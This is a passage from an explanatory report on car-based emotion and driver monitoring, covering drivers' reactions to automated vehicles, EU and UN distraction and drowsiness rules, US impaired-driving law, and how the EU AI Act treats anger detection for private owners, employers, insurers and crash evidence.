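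Unease may have a similar effect. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports a web-based experiment in which 36 drivers interacted with automated and human-driven vehicles. Drivers classed as aggressive or moderate felt more anxious with the automated vehicles and were more likely to respond aggressively. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), everyone who noticed that automated cars behaved differently changed their own driving, some by speeding up to get ahead and others by keeping their distance.

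These reactions make drivers harder to predict, because a driver's style depends partly on which car is in front of them. A model trained only on human traffic, as SocialTraj was, could predict that a driver will wait for an automated car when that driver has learned not to.

Some people are also openly hostile to automated cars, though most collisions can be explained without hostility. In many of the crash reports reviewed in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a human driver hit a Waymo that was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In one crash that looks deliberate, an SUV cut off a Waymo, reversed into it when it stopped, then pulled forward and reversed into it again. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that a man blocked and hit a Waymo with a passenger inside. The car drove off only once he had stepped far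 enough away, and recognising his anger would not have given it a safe way past him.

Designers can make exploitation less rewarding by making the car less timid. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymos, once the most polite cars on the road, have become more assertive. The car in the bully-proofing experiment went further and adapted its driving to punish people who took its right of way, and they then took it significantly less often. The experiment left open how this would work alongside the safety features of a real car, which would still have to brake for a driver who refused to give way.

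## What the law allows and requires of emotion sensing in cars

The main European, UN and US rules on driver monitoring cover distraction, drowsiness, impairment and whether the driver is available to take over. None of them requires a car to detect emotion. Carmakers may add emotion sensing, but the EU lists it as a high-risk use of AI and bans most uses of it at work.

### The EU's distraction and drowsiness warnings

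The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new vehicles to warn drowsy and distracted drivers. The drowsiness rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), have applied since July 2022. The distraction rule covered new types of vehicle from July 2024 and all new vehicles from July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023). Reason's *European cars are spying on their drivers* (2026) reported that it has applied to every new passenger car sold in the EU since 7 July 2026.

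Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), the distraction warning system tracks the driver's gaze, which in practice requires a camera. It must warn a driver who looks for too long at the lower part of the cabin, roughly more than 30° below eye level, where a phone in the lap would be. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more and 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. A car travels about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h, but about 83 metres in 6 seconds just below that speed. Depending on the car, drivers can switch off the warning or the whole system, but whatever they switch off comes back on at the next start.

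The rules don't require a warning every time a driver changes the radio station or glances at a passenger, although some critics cited by Reason fear this. A glance shorter than the limit doesn't trigger a required warning, and a passenger's face is normally outside the monitored area. Manufacturers may add stricter warnings, though, so some cars could be more intrusive than others.

The drowsiness system judges drowsiness mainly from how the car moves. Typical signs are fewer small steering corrections, more large and sudden ones, and wandering within the lane. The system must warn the driver by the time they reach level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, "Sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

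A driver who argues on the phone while looking at the road would get no distraction warning under these rules. Manufacturers may use extra inputs to detect cognitive distraction, and these could include an estimate of the driver's emotion. The Commission is studying cognitive distraction, among other subjects, and plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027. Even if those requirements cover cognitive distraction, a car might only have to detect that the driver isn't concentrating, not whether they are angry.

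### What the warning systems may store

Article 6 of the 2019 regulation bars both systems from continuously recording or retaining data beyond what they need. They must delete the data immediately after processing and may never make it available to third parties. The distraction system also may not identify the driver.

These limits apply to the two warning systems, but might not cover a separate emotion feature that used the same camera. The EU's general data protection law would still apply to that feature, so the carmaker would need a legal basis, such as consent, to process the data and could not freely reuse it for other purposes.

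Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* reports that privacy advocates warn regulators cannot independently audit manufacturers. It also repeats a third-hand report, originally from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, that Volvo processes monitoring data on external servers. If that is accurate, regulators would need to find out which data leaves the car and who can access it.

### Euro NCAP, Level 3 cars and drunk driving

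| Rule or rating | What the car has to detect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU warnings | Drowsiness, long visual distraction | Mandatory |
| Euro NCAP | Distraction, phone use, impairment, sleep, an unresponsive driver | Voluntary rating |
| EU and UN rules for Level 3 | Whether the driver is available | Mandatory for approval |
| US impaired-driving law | Impairment or illegal blood alcohol | No final rule yet |

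Euro NCAP is a safety rating that carmakers use in their marketing, and ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring, 15 of them for distraction and phone use and 10 for drowsiness, sleep, unresponsiveness and impairment from causes such as alcohol or drugs. It gives no points for detecting emotion.

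To earn full points, the car has to respond as well as detect. For example, it must trigger a collision warning or automatic braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver. At 100 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in that time. A carmaker could apply the same response to a driver its system rated as angry.

For cars with conditional automation, the EU regulation requires a system that monitors the driver's availability. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, defines availability by physical signs. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must detect at least two signs of availability within 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. A furious driver can easily meet these criteria. Regulation No. 157 also provides a firmer guarantee than the general definition of Level 3, because it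 requires the car to stop by itself if the driver ignores a takeover request, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

The UN's vehicle forum is also considering international versions of the EU warnings. The proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) is based on the EU rule and covers prolonged visual distraction.

In the US, a 2021 law orders NHTSA to require technology that passively detects impaired driving or illegal blood alcohol and then prevents or limits driving. The law doesn't mention emotion. NHTSA missed the 2024 deadline and told Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) that it knew of no commercially available system that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against defunding the rule, as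 Hoodline's *D.C. pushes car kill switch plan* (2026) reports.

NHTSA's main worry is false alarms. It warned that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. The number could be higher, because Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and one error per thousand trips would be 227 million errors. Emotion recognition is far less accurate than 99.9%, so it is much too unreliable to justify stopping a car.

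Reason reports that NHTSA now aims to finish the rule by 2027. In June 2026, the agency proposed a study of a prototype that would combine gaze, heart rate variability, lane position and time to collision. Heart rate variability can reflect stress, so research on impairment might produce sensors that could later estimate emotion.

### How the AI Act defines emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. An introductory recital lists anger among its examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

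The Commission applied this exclusion to drivers in draft guidelines. As Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains, a system that infers a professional driver's fatigue to prevent an accident is not emotion recognition. The same camera may therefore fall under the definition when it is used to detect an angry scowl, but not when it is used to detect drooping eyelids. The legal definition differs here from Russell's circle, which includes sleepiness.

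The AI Act uses "biometric data" in a broad sense. The law firm Freshfields lists facial expressions, typing patterns, body postures and movements among the data it covers. The distraction rule uses the term only for data that can identify a person. A camera that never identifies anyone can therefore comply with the distraction rule and still count as emotion recognition under the AI Act.

Systems that use no biometric data are outside the definition, such as one that predicts a driver's annoyance from a traffic jam. Steering and pedal use is harder to classify because it is a pattern of bodily behaviour, much like typing.

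### What the Act bans and what it regulates

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, "except where the use is intended for medical or safety reasons", as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). The ban was not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is generally legal. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice.

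Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Some listed systems can be exempt from these duties if they pose no significant risk, unless they profile individuals, as a system that rates a driver's anger probably does. Article 50 separately requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it.

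The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It delayed the high-risk rules but left the workplace ban in place.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Workplace ban | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
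| High-risk rules for systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The two dates for the high-risk rules come from Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026). COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the delay does not affect the duty to inform.

### How the Act treats type-approved cars

Cars need official approval before manufacturers can sell them. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, most of the Act does not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of an approved vehicle, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act created this duty by amending the vehicle regulations, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists among the amended laws.

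If an anger detector only chooses music, it is hardly a safety component, and the ordinary high-risk rules for emotion recognition should apply. If it affects when the car brakes or asks the driver to take over, the carmaker could argue that it is a safety component and that the vehicle rules apply instead. But the detector would still be on the Annex III list, and the Act doesn't make clear which classification prevails.

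Read literally, Article 2(2) would also exempt safety components from the workplace ban and the duty to inform. A court would probably not accept this reading, because the ban has its own safety exception, which would be less necessary if safety components were already exempt. A cautious carmaker would assume that both the ban and the duty apply.

### A private car that detects anger

A private car can legally film its owner's face and play calming music when it detects anger, because the workplace ban does not apply. The carmaker would probably have to meet the high-risk requirements, starting in December 2027 if the feature counts as a listed use or August 2028 if it counts as part of a product.

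The Act's duty to inform falls on "deployers", those who use an AI system under their own authority, but excludes people who do so for personal, non-professional purposes. An owner using the car privately therefore has no duty under the Act to tell a passenger that the car is analysing their face. The carmaker may have this duty if it runs the feature as an online service. Data protection law also requires the carmaker to inform people whenever it controls the processing of their data.

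The result can change if the owner uses the same car to deliver parcels for an employer. The car then becomes a workplace, a term that Freshfields explains covers any setting in which a person works. A carmaker that sells one model to families and fleets would be wise to let fleets turn the feature off completely.

### A delivery firm that monitors its drivers' anger

A delivery firm that scored drivers' anger to find out who was rude to customers would break the ban. If it used the same software only to prevent crashes, it could rely on the safety exception, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret that exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, and the use must be strictly necessary and proportionate. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify for the exception.

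The firm would find it hard to show that anger monitoring is necessary. It can already measure speeding, tailgating and hard braking without filming anyone's face, and emotion recognition software makes many errors and may work worse for some groups of drivers. The firm's case would be stronger if a trial showed that anger alerts prevented crashes that alerts about speed and following distance did not. If the firm then used the alerts to decide bonuses or dismissals, it would no longer be using them only for safety.

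Even if the exception applies, the firm must tell its drivers about the system. Once the high-risk rules take effect, the firm will also have to inform workers' representatives before using the system. The ban does not cover fatigue monitoring, so a firm that wants to prevent crashes has a much simpler legal option.

### Insurers and carmakers

Insurers can price risk without estimating emotion. Usage-based policies record braking, acceleration, speed, mileage and sometimes the time and place of a trip, as Mihalascu explains in *Does Your Car Know If You're An Aggressive Driver?*. Some insurers offer discounts for safe driving, while others may also raise premiums. Intent is hard to infer from the resulting scores, since a driver who brakes hard may be reckless or may be frightened by a sudden hazard.

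The insurer may also get data from the carmaker. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling drivers' location and driving data without properly informing them or getting their consent. Some of the data went to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used it to set premiums. The proposed settlement barred the company from giving such data to those agencies for five years. Carmakers could pass on an anger score in the same way where the law did not prevent it, and drivers would find the score harder to dispute than a record of their speed.

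### An anger record after a crash

EU law requires new cars to carry an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking just before, during and after a collision. The 2019 regulation does not list emotion among that data. The recorder must keep the data anonymous, and national authorities may receive it only for accident research and analysis. UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a Level 3 car to record when the automation was on and when it issued a takeover request, which helps to establish whether the person or the system was driving.

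These limits would not cover an anger log on a carmaker's or employer's server. Courts can often order companies to hand over relevant records, subject to national rules on evidence and privacy. In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives the owner or lessee rights over data in the car's event recorder, but it does not clearly cover emotion data stored elsewhere. Any anger record a company keeps could therefore become evidence.

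A car's record of a driver's anger would be weak evidence against the driver, because most alarms for mild anger would probably be false, and even an angry driver may not have caused the crash. An injured person could also use the record against the carmaker, arguing that the car detected anger and handed control to the driver anyway. That risk gives carmakers a reason to delete emotion estimates at once, or not to make them.

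### The safety case and the privacy case

The Commission and NHTSA make the main safety case for monitoring. The Commission estimates that distraction contributes to 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe, and fatigue to 10% to 25%. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where a driver was over the usual US alcohol limit, about 30% of all traffic deaths. Carscoops says driver monitoring could save 25,000 lives by 2038, but the Commission gave that estimate for the whole package of new safety features, which also includes automatic emergency braking.

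Elizabeth Nolan Brown argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the EU mandate turns private cars into surveillance systems and that nobody knows how regulators will enforce the limits on data. She is more concerned about the US law, because it would let a car refuse to drive and owners probably could not disable the system. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must solve before it can propose a rule.

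The safety case for sensing drunkenness, drowsiness and distraction is strong, but the case for sensing anger is much weaker. Visible emotion accounts for perhaps 1% or 2% of crashes, by the earlier rough estimate, and cars measure it poorly. The privacy objection to sensing anger is also stronger, because a record of when someone was angry reveals more about their private life than a record of when they looked at the radio. Estimating emotion inside the car and deleting the result immediately would address much of that objection, but it would leave researchers without the data needed to find out whether emotion sensing prevents crashes.
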